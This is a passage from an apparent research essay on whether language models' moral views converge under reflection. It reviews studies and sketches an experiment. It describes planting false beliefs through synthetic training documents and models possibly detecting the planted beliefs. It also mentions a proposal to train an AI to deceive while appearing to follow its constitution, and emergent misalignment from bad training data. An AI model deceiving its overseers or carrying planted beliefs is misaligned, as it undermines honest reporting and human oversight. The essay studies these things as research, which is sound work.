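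Changing the training objective looks more promising, given what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found. For example, a language model could learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting what comes next. Nobody knows how much this would change the model's moral views, and it would still need post-training before it could discuss them.

Systems that aren't neural networks could differ more. Beisbart and colleagues' procedure gives the preference for simple theories an explicit weight, so an experimenter can lower that weight and see whether the conclusion changes, which is much harder to do with a network. But the procedure needs a fixed list of sentences to work on, and if a language model wrote the list, the list could carry the model's bias. Other kinds of learning program may also favour simple rules, because the 2018 argument comes from one that isn't only about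 neural networks.

Humans learn from far less text than language models do, and from much besides text. But they share evolved values with the people who wrote the models' training data, and many philosophers also like neat principles. If humans and models agreed, these common human sources could easily explain it. Disagreement would be more informative. Suppose every network ended up with the same tidy principle, whatever texts it was trained on, while thoughtful people who had read the same texts kept insisting on exceptions. The experimenter would then have good reason to suspect that the principle came from deep learning.

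## What have experiments with reflecting models found so far?

Researchers have let language models rewrite their own instructions, reason about an unfamiliar moral case, search for coherent moral answers, practise moral argument and debate one another. They did not deliberately give the models different values in any of these experiments. The four copies of Mistral 7B trained on different constitutions did start with different values, but nobody asked them to reflect. The results mainly show how models behave when they reflect, and how easily an experimenter could misread the outcome.

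### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to write their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, talk to a copy of itself that was using the draft, and then adopt the draft, discard it or declare that it had finished. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it had to make itself happier, and three in which it had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Almost all of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 versions.

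Stroganov uses "convergence" to mean a model declaring that it has finished, which we call stopping. The models differed greatly in how readily they stopped.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped (of 9) | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% |
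| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, and it reached 101 versions without stopping. In one of the runs where Gemini was trying to become happier, it kept returning to the same two identities. It called itself the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and each time it became the Gardener in the next version. In version 15 it gave up weaving because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and in another version it gave up gardening because the Gardener's responsibilities felt like a burden. The formal model of reflective equilibrium can't cycle like this, because its score never falls. A language model has no such guarantee, so its end point may depend on when the experimenter stops it.

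Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of the nine runs of each of the six models, which came from four companies. The later rounds of revision didn't produce this agreement, because those values were already in the first version that the models adopted. All six models were also finished assistants, whose makers had trained them to be honest and clear. Stroganov asked five of them to describe their values without any system prompt, and each model's final prompts resembled its own description more than the other models' descriptions. (The paper calls these "base models", but they had all been through post-training.) The models therefore probably had these values before the rewriting began, though this result can't show whether the values came from pretraining or post-training.

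The paper also compares the final prompts by checking which of 14 kinds of value word each one contains. The overlap between two prompts is the number of kinds found in both, divided by the number found in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and growth, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The overlap averaged 0.59 between final prompts by the same model and 0.48 between those by different models, so each model's final prompts were still distinctive, but only slightly.

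These figures don't show whether the models moved closer together. Measuring that would require the overlap between different models' first prompts as well as their last, and Stroganov doesn't report it.

The rewriting may not have changed much besides the wording. To test this, Stroganov had each model answer questions under an old prompt and its replacement, then judge the two answers without knowing which was which. For 20 changes from its longest run, GPT-4o never reliably preferred either answer. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in eight comparisons and better in three. Most of the questions were ordinary requests rather than moral ones, so the models' moral views could still have shifted. An experimenter who lets reflectors amend their constitutions should compare their answers to moral questions as well as the amended texts.

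### Two informal trials

In the amateur test about a mining colony, the model had to decide whether to capture the native Veth and use them as unpaid labour. It read that this would cut costs by 40% and triple output, that no law protected the Veth, and that nobody outside would ever find out. The prompt described the Veth only by their behaviour, such as forming bonds that last for years and showing distress when someone breaks those bonds.

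The author reports that 97 of 100 trials went against the plan, but their own table doesn't support that figure. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, refused to engage in any of its 20 trials, which leaves 80. The other models rejected the plan in 73 of those (91%) and either accepted it or gave no clear answer in the remaining seven.

The author counted a trial as "converged" only if the model treated the Veth's interests as a reason for rejecting the plan, which it did in 51 trials. In the other 22 rejections, the model mostly cited business risks, such as a revolt. The "converged" share rose from 50% for the smallest model to 80% for the most capable one that took part. The difference is six trials out of 20, which could be due to chance. Nobody else checked the author's classifications.

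The prompt also pushed the models towards rejecting the plan. It had them consider what follows from overriding a creature's interests, and then whether being able to do so without consequences should matter. A model that has already learned to condemn slavery can answer that with almost no reflection.

In one of the trials that went the other way, a small Llama model inferred that the Veth had preferences and that the plan would override them. It then recommended the plan because the company could use the Veth's problem-solving skills. The model understood the facts about the Veth but gave their interests no weight. Anyone who expects good reasoning alone to make models' values converge has to explain why a better reasoner would not do the same.

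In the other informal trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a constitution six times, each time after testing the current text on 25 situations and collecting criticism from 13 "expert evaluators". The premise was that the text would stabilize only if morality rests on real patterns in human life and isn't merely a product of culture. The text did stabilize, and the evaluators' satisfaction rose from 47% to 85%.

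Claude played all 13 evaluators, including a safety researcher and a cultural anthropologist, so their agreement came from a single model. Claude also revised the constitution and wrote almost all of the report.

The scoring also changed between rounds. In the early rounds, the imaginary safety researcher kept asking for more warnings, and an imaginary advocate of helpfulness kept asking for fewer. From the fourth round, evaluators counted as satisfied if the evidence persuaded them, rather than if they were happy with the text, and in the last round they received a rating scale with this definition. The starting and final scores may not measure the same thing. The starting score was 47% although none of the 13 evaluators was satisfied, while the final score of 85% is the share who were satisfied, 11 out of 13.

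The constitution's absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons, remained through all six rounds. But they were in the text from the beginning, so according to the write-up, the trial can't show whether Claude would have added them if they had been missing. Because the trial used only one model and one starting text, it could show only that the revisions stopped.

### Base models' coherent answers match people's

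Post-training could explain the results of both informal trials. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) avoided this problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* by using four base models, which had not been trained to be assistants.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a list of claims true or false. One was "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". A program labels a few claims at random, then keeps adding and changing labels to raise a score. The score is higher when the model can easily predict each label from the others, and lower when labels contradict one another. The method uses no human labels and is similar to the coherence search of Qiu and colleagues.

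Alizadeh and colleagues then compared the labels with people's moral judgments. On 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, each of the four models' labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time. The smallest Llama model had done barely better than chance when it answered the same questions directly. On everyday cases from another collection, ETHICS, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%.

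This is the best evidence so far that a moral outlook can emerge from reflection without anyone training a model to express it. It also implies that the models often agree with each other, even though the search began with random labels. If two models each match people on at least 81% of true-or-false claims, they must match each other on at least 62%.

But the standard of success was agreement with people's opinions. The Norm Bank records its participants' opinions without any claim that they are right. The ETHICS judgments came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they disagreed too much. Similar people wrote much of the models' pretraining text. A program that looks for labels such a model can easily predict from one another should find the most common pattern of moral judgment in that text, whether or not the pattern is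 wise. The pretraining text may even have included some of the test cases, because the longer ones in ETHICS came from Reddit.

Alizadeh and colleagues note that the method seems to work only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. That would help explain why it did much worse on the questions labelled utilitarian, where Mistral improved only from 49% to 60%. One of these questions is whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles whenever you find him, or to play until he is tired enough to nap without whining. People probably write much less about comparisons like this than about whether it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. The question is also a matter of taste, so moral insight might not help with it.

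In another test, models judged whether various groups of people have certain human rights. Coherent labelling reduced the error rate from about 12% to 4%. But the scoring treats a model as wrong if it denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country, even though the model may only be describing North Korean law. The models made fewer errors on statements about which rights people *should* have.

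Running the same search on talkie's base model would help to distinguish moral insight from opinions common in human text. If the most coherent labels classed the claim that a wife must obey her husband as true, the method would be recovering the opinions in the model's training text. A label of false would be much harder to explain by the text alone, although feminist writing from before 1931 might still have had some influence.

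### Arguing better without judging better

Because reflection depends on argument, rewarding a model for arguing well might improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It wrote eight arguments each time and compared every pair itself, in both orders. Training then made it more likely to produce arguments like the winners.

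This is a small-scale version of Bentham's Bulldog's ladder, except that the model graded its own arguments. The table shows the model's results on tests that weren't part of its training.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives advice indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
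| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve, and it got slightly worse at fables. It also used words like "must" and "should" much more often. Training wasn't necessary for consistency. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues instead put four worked examples in the original model's prompt, it changed its verdict after a swap only 2.1% of the time.

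The fables are an imperfect test of moral judgment, since finding a fable's moral is partly reading comprehension. A larger model might also gain more from the training. But the result is a warning for the convergence experiment, because models can seem to converge when they have only become more decisive. They could also seem to converge because they side with whoever tells the story. Suppose an experimenter asks two models to reconsider a wife's duty to obey, using a story the wife tells. Both might side with her and seem to have converged, but both might have sided with her husband if he had told the story.

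The model also became a less consistent judge of arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it pairs of arguments that people had already rated. It failed to pick a consistent winner in 33.5% of the pairs before training and 47.3% afterwards. On the pairs where it picked a consistent winner both times, it agreed with the human ratings about 82% of the time before and after training, so its standards hadn't changed much. Still, it would be a problem for a ladder of AI philosophers if each generation found it harder to tell which of two arguments was better.

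### What happens when models debate?

In the experiments described so far, the models worked alone. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models from different developers judge 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each model first voted privately and gave a reason. If the vote wasn't unanimous, all five saw the votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds.

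The five models were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and on 94.7% afterwards. Todorov and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a dilemma affected each model's choices. A value of 0.5 means the feature made the model 50 percentage points more likely to spare a group. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the five models for three of the nine features.

| Preference | Before debate | After debate |
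|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans over animals | 0.14 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Sparing more lives | 0.39 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Sparing the young | −0.20 to 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.29 |

Averaged over all nine features and all pairs of models, the distance between the models fell from about 0.27 to 0.03. The models started with different views, although nobody had arranged this. The drop is very strong convergence in the sense that matters for the experiment, but it is poor evidence that the models had found the right answers.

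The models mostly went along with the majority. A model that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote of one that began in the majority. Qwen's private votes were the closest of the five to the human preferences in the original experiment, but it was also most often in the minority. It changed its vote in about a third of the dilemmas and finished as far from the human preferences as the others. Human preferences aren't the moral truth, and Todorov and colleagues don't claim that the debates made the models' views morally worse. But Qwen would probably have ended up with different views if it had debated four different models.

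Suppose five models each have a 0.7 chance of endorsing a moral claim if it is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false, and that their errors are independent. If three privately endorse the claim and two reject it, two of the endorsements cancel out the two rejections. With one endorsement left, the result is only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

If the two dissenting models switch their votes to match the majority, an experimenter who sees only the final vote and treats it as five independent endorsements will think the result is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She would overestimate the strength of her evidence by a factor of about 30, because the models that switched had learned only how the others voted.

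Debate can also spread good arguments. If a dissenter changes its vote because another model pointed out a mistake in its reasoning, the change has some value. However, Todorov and colleagues can't distinguish this from conformity, because the models saw one another's votes and arguments together, and the larger side also contributed more arguments. Only the private votes from before the discussion could count as separate pieces of evidence, and even those came from models trained on much the same text.

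## How should the experiment be built to tell moral insight from shared bias?

When five models debated one another, they became almost unanimous without any sign that they had found better answers. A good experiment would let a researcher recognise that kind of agreement. Nobody seems to have published a full design that does this. The design sketched below is untested and its results are invented, though researchers have used several of its parts for other purposes.

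### Crossing the possible causes

The experimenter picks two options for each thing that might influence where a reflector ends up:

- Corpus: English text from before 1931, or the modern web.
- Constitution: one that judges acts by their results, or one that judges them by duties.
- Architecture: two different kinds of network.
- Random seed: two different random starts.

She then builds every combination in a factorial design, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, reflectors. She introduces the constitution only in post-training, so she needs eight pretraining runs and makes two copies of each resulting model.

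If all the old-text models had one architecture and all the modern-text models had the other, a researcher couldn't tell whether the text or the architecture had caused a difference. In the factorial design, she can compare the eight old-text reflectors with the eight modern-text ones, and both groups contain the same mix of architectures and other factors.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger grid of this kind, with 1,050 models covering every combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and 3 seeds. They wanted to predict which corpus would produce the most accurate large model, and didn't study values. But even among their largest models, changing only the seed made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora. So a small difference between two reflectors, each trained with a single seed, may be due to chance,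 and the experimenter needs more than one seed to measure how much results vary by chance.

The reflectors should also be about equally capable, because capability may affect how much models agree. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral foundations and that the differences grow with capability.

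After the 16 reflectors finish reflecting, the experimenter divides their remaining disagreement among its causes. For example, their final ratings of the claim that a wife must obey her husband might average 0.30. To find how much a factor with two options contributes to the variance, the experimenter halves the gap between the two groups' average ratings and squares the result.

| Cause | Average final ratings | Contribution | Share |
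|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.40 (old), 0.20 (modern) | 0.0100 | 77% |
| Architecture | 0.34, 0.26 | 0.0016 | 12% |
| Constitution | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Seeds and interactions between factors | – | 0.0010 | 8% |

If the two corpora had started at 0.8 and 0.1, the choice of corpus would have contributed 0.1225 before reflection. Reflection would then have removed more than nine tenths of that effect, but the choice of corpus would still be the main cause of the remaining disagreement.

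This method can only explain differences between reflectors. All 16 are neural networks that learned from human writing, so these shared traits contribute nothing to the variance. If every reflector ended at exactly 0.30 because of a bias they all shared, the table would contain only zeros. The experimenter needs the controls described below to detect a shared bias.

### What to fix before anyone reflects

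The reflectors need to be isolated from one another in training as well as in reflection. No reflector should learn from another's text, and no single teacher model should write examples for all of them. If the experimenter can't avoid using a modern model to grade their conversational training, she can at least use different graders and treat the choice of grader as another factor in the experiment.

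She should also publish her measures and how she will analyze them before she sees any results. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that only around half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, often because researchers choose how to present their data after seeing it. Studies that journals accepted based on a preregistered plan have held up much better. When several analyses are reasonable, he suggests running them all and looking at the spread of results.

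The experiment should also fix the number of rounds of reflection and collect ratings after each one. Stroganov found that models have stable habits about when to stop revising their prompts. Without a fixed number, the experimenter might compare one model after three rounds with another after twenty.

Reflectors that start with the same rating may also differ in how readily they change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that language models can make the same prediction, with equal evidence behind it, and still respond differently to new evidence. Two reflectors might both rate a wife's duty to obey at 0.8, yet one might drop to 0.3 after a single good objection while the other stays at 0.8. The experimenter can test for this by giving spare copies of every reflector the same few arguments and recording how far their ratings move.

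### Four controls

The first control tests whether reflection corrects mistakes at all. The experimenter teaches half of the reflectors a false fact and checks whether reflection removes the resulting disagreement with the other half.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a way to give a model a false belief. They had one model write articles, textbook pages and other documents as if a false claim were true. They then trained another model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Models trained this way generally used their false beliefs in related tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven.

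The false beliefs were hard to remove. Most survived when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. One model wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still answered 450°F. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to remove.

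The reflectors may therefore fail this test, and if they do, there seems to be little reason to trust their reflection about ethics. But the test is fair only if reflection could expose the error. A model trained on text from before 2025 can't work out by thinking whether Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The false oven temperature is a better test because it conflicts with thousands of recipes the model has read.

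Another control uses conventions and tastes, where there is no true answer. The experimenter might train half of the reflectors to prefer calendars that start the week on Monday and the other half to prefer a Sunday start. If reflection makes their preferences converge, it is probably making the reflectors more alike regardless of the subject, which is likely to affect their moral ratings too.

A convention with an obvious common answer would spoil this control. If half of the reflectors began with the view that a red light should mean go, they would all quickly agree on stop, because they have all read countless times that red means stop. The experimenter would then overestimate homogenisation and might mistake real moral progress for it. She should test each question on untrained copies of the models and keep only those whose answers split about evenly for both corpora.

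For the third control, she trains the same arbitrary moral norm into every reflector, such as that counting the steps of another person's staircase is wrong. The reflectors then begin in full agreement, so she measures how many still accept the norm after reflection. If all 16 do, she knows that this agreement came from training, and she should treat their agreement on other questions as weaker evidence of moral insight.

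If the reflectors all reject the norm, that is only mildly reassuring, because a silly rule added late in training is much easier to drop than an assumption found throughout human writing. A reflector might also reject the norm because it noticed that the norm was planted, not because it saw that the norm was unjustified. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple detector that could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal numbers, and they warn that a clever enough model might use similar clues. The experimenter should therefore include norms that sound more sensible, such as a rule against accepting a gift from someone on the day you ask them for a favour.

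The last control is sham reflection, in which a reflector does the same amount of computation without any relevant reasoning. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that repeatedly instructing a model to correct itself activates moral concepts, which makes the model less uncertain and its performance more stable. An instruction to reflect might therefore make reflectors' views converge even if their arguments had no effect, which is a good reason to include this control.

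*SRPO* (2026) describes a way of training models with their own reflections, and it includes several sham reflections that would suit this experiment. In one version, the model receives a reflection on a different problem, with the same form and typical length. In others, the researchers shuffle the reflection's words or sentences, or replace it with a fixed template. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar control, random text of matching length, for studies of how examples in a prompt affect a model's internal representations. If shuffled arguments about marriage bring the reflectors' views together as much as readable ones do, the content of the arguments probably isn't causing the convergence.

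### A worked example

Suppose the average distance between reflectors is 0.60 at the start on all three kinds of question, and reflection has these effects:

| Questions | Distance before | Distance after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Conventions and tastes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Planted errors | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |

Reflection halved moral disagreement, reducing the distance by 0.30, but it also reduced the distance on conventions by 0.24, where there was nothing to discover. If homogenisation affects both kinds of question equally, it explains four fifths of the moral convergence and leaves a fall of 0.06 that moral insight might explain. Other shared biases could also explain that remainder.

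The reflectors did much better at finding the planted factual errors than on the moral questions, so poor reasoning is a less likely explanation for the weak moral result. However, moral questions may be harder than questions about oven temperatures.

The comparison works only if homogenisation is equally strong for both kinds of question, and it may not be. Companies train their models to be tactful about abortion and probably care much less about calendars, so homogenisation could be stronger on moral questions. In that case, even the remaining 0.06 might not be insight. The experimenter also shouldn't subtract the effect of sham reflection on top of the effect on conventions, because the extra computation may itself cause the homogenisation.

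A gap of ten percentage points could also be due to chance. Resampling the questions and the pretraining runs would show how much the gap varies. She should resample whole pretraining runs rather than single reflectors, because the two copies from each run are closely related.

### Did they meet in the middle?

Reflectors can converge by averaging their views or by finding a better one, and the distance between them falls by the same amount either way. In the oven example, half of the reflectors start at 450°F and half at 350°F. If they all end at 400°F, they have averaged their views and reached a temperature that nobody recommended. If they all end at 350°F, the half that started at 450°F has corrected its error.

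With moral claims, the experimenter can compare the average rating before and after reflection. If the two groups begin at 0.8 and 0.1 and both end near 0.45, averaging is the obvious explanation, though ratings that drifted to the middle out of confusion would look the same. If both groups end at 0.02, neither averaging nor drift can explain the result, because 0.02 is below both starting ratings.

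The reflectors might also agree on a view that isn't on the scale. Suppose one group starts by thinking that the husband should decide for the household, and the other that husband and wife should decide everything jointly. After reflection, both conclude that each decision should belong to whoever has to live with its consequences. The experimenter would miss this if she measured only agreement with the original two views. She should also measure agreement with many claims that no reflector accepts at the start, and have people read the final arguments for ideas that her list left out.

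A new shared view is good evidence against averaging, but it doesn't rule out shared bias. In the octopus example, a shared preference for simple rules could lead two networks to a principle that neither started with. A true view also needn't be new, as in the oven example.

### Shulman's epistemic constitutions

The design so far gives the AI systems different values. Shulman proposes varying their methods of reasoning instead, and testing those methods on questions with known answers to find out which ones work.

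It begins with a set of epistemic constitutions. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes such a document as setting norms for how an AI should weigh evidence, handle uncertainty, and decide whose testimony to believe. It argues that these norms are harder to instil than ethical rules. A developer can use an ethical rule to filter a model's answers, but an epistemic norm has to guide the reasoning that leads to them. Bentham's Bulldog lists several ways in which the constitutions could differ:

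- how much weight they give to intuitions
- how they rank the virtues of a theory, and how they trade simplicity against fit with the data
- whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles
- how they extend lessons from factual questions to other kinds

In the interview, Shulman gives examples of rules a constitution might contain, such as considering whether you would judge an argument the same way if it helped the other political side. A developer can teach a model such rules with ordinary constitutional training.

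The developer then gives the resulting AIs questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and sees which constitutions lead to the most accurate answers. Shulman wants the winning constitution to be as small and simple as possible, because otherwise someone could rig the test, in the extreme case by writing a constitution that lists the answer to every question. He would also train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow the constitution, to see whether the rules are strict enough to stop it.

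Because many philosophical questions are harder than these, he suggests another test: giving the AIs only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether their reasoning leads them to quantum mechanics or modern AI. Vintage models would be natural candidates. Finally, the developer asks the most successful AIs about ethics and other matters where nobody can check the answers. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several winners, so that the quirks of any one constitution matter less.

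Shulman points out that the historical test gives few independent data points, because there is only one history. Training an AI to predict quantum mechanics correctly also gives it hints about nuclear weapons, so its success in predicting nuclear weapons is weaker evidence. Forecasts about millions of separate people's lives would give much more independent data, but they are very different from the big theoretical questions.

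Choosing the winners also creates a new shared cause of agreement. Suppose the tests reward a strong preference for simple theories, because physics happens to follow simple laws. All the winning AIs would then bring that preference to ethics, where it might be a mistake, and their agreement would partly reflect how the developer selected them.

### Does success on checkable questions carry over to ethics?

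Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail because ethics may depend more on starting with the right intuitions than reasoning about facts does. Good reasoning about facts may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas careful moral reasoning from bad intuitions could produce a consistent but mistaken view.

The most direct evidence comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good answers, such as which considerations an answer should mention, and a language model judged which criteria each answer met. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they did on MoReBench.

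Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test makes models look worse than they are. By their count, 44% of the experts' criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rules required, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. If the scores are that sensitive to wording, the lack of a clear link with mathematics may partly reflect a poor measure.

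Their results also suggest that general ability helps. On 100 of the cases, three leading models scored 68% to 72% for their written analyses, and four much smaller ones scored 54% to 58%. But this compares only seven models, and the leading ones may just write in a style that meets more of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write their own lists of criteria, the small models covered almost as many of the experts' points as the leading ones did.

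Neither paper can show whether good reasoners reach true moral conclusions. The benchmark was meant to be neutral, so experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. The benchmark can measure how thorough a moral argument is, but an argument for the wrong conclusion could still score high.

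In online debate about the plan, one defender argued that the same people tend to be good at both science and philosophy, because intelligence and careful thinking are useful in both. A critic replied that cryptographers have to be intelligent and extremely careful, but most of them aren't especially good philosophers. This suggests that philosophy takes something more, perhaps a sense of which questions matter. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because most cryptographers have never tried to become philosophers.

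Another suggestion is to test the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. This would catch an AI that reasons well about physics and badly about everything else. It would also reward agreement with present-day philosophers, a bias the experiment is meant to avoid. Critics have also suggested judging the epistemic rules by whether they seem plausible, as well as by their track record. That seems sensible, though it again relies on human judgment about philosophy.

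Shulman's best argument is that many historical defences of unjust practices relied on bad factual claims or bad logic. For example, people argued that women should be kept out of certain professions because they didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, there would be no need to keep them out. An AI could reject that argument without any special moral insight. If much moral disagreement is like this, skills learned in subjects where answers can be checked will carry over to moral questions quite well. They will be less useful for disagreements that would remain after everyone accepted the same facts, such as how much a shrimp's suffering matters.

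The experiment could partly separate moral insight from shared bias by giving AI systems different epistemic constitutions (written principles for how to reason) and scoring them on questions with known answers. The experimenter would then check whether the best reasoners agree with one another more than the worst do, both on moral questions and on conventions. If good reasoning leads towards moral truth, the best reasoners should agree more on moral questions but not on conventions. If agreement rises equally on both, their reasoning skill is probably making them more alike in general.

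### What would each result support?

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Large fall on moral questions, little on conventions; planted errors and norms removed | Moral insight, or a deeper shared bias that the controls can't reach |
| Similar falls on moral questions and conventions | General homogenisation |
| Sham reflection works as well as real reflection | An effect of the instructions or the extra computation, not of the arguments |
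| Moral convergence, but every reflector keeps the planted norm | Little, since reflection leaves shared training biases in place |
| Final views differ mainly by architecture | An influence of inductive bias on moral views |
| Planted errors removed, but moral differences remain | Several possible end points, or moral questions that are too hard for these models |
| Neither errors nor moral differences removed | Nothing about morality, because the reflection was too weak |

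Even the best result would not prove that the AI systems found moral truths, because they all learned from human text and no control in this design can remove that influence. It would still rule out several simpler explanations. The experiment can more easily provide strong evidence that convergence is *not* moral insight, because any one of several controls could reveal a simpler cause.

### Cost and hazards

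Pretraining is the main expense. *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models built for research, included only one trained copy of each model because a rigorous study with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing.

The present design needs far fewer runs. A common estimate of the number of operations in training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model the size of talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text, takes about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion operations, or 2 × 10²². A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 14,000 hours. Eight such models would take about 113,000 hours, or $225,000 at $2 an hour. Real projects can cost much more. Magnusson and colleagues' smaller models took about 820,000 hours of computing, more than ten times the estimate from the same calculation, so a budget of a few million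 dollars would be safer.

Giving copies of an existing model different constitutions costs very little, so it would make sense to try the controls on those copies first. If they can't correct planted errors, pretraining new reflectors would probably waste money.

Planting the errors is risky because training a model on bad material can affect more than the intended subject. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained on bad answers to trivia questions, or on bad code, later described their own moral attitudes to care, equality and loyalty differently. A false oven temperature is much less harmful, but the experimenter should still measure the reflectors' moral views again after planting it. She could also plant the errors in separate copies that are left out of the moral comparison.

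The starting values pose a more serious hazard. The test is most informative when the models begin far apart, which may tempt researchers to train one that sincerely defends slavery or racial hierarchy. That model would also have to be capable for its reflection to be worth anything, and a capable model with repugnant values could do real harm if someone stole it or connected it to the internet. Even in isolation, a model that kept its view after many rounds of objections would have written an unusually persuasive case for that view.

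Researchers can reduce these risks by starting with disagreements that decent people still have, such as how to weigh duties to family against duties to strangers. When they need historical views, they can run the first trials on models too weak to be dangerous, give the models no tools, and keep the parameters private. They should also read the transcripts before deciding whether to publish them.
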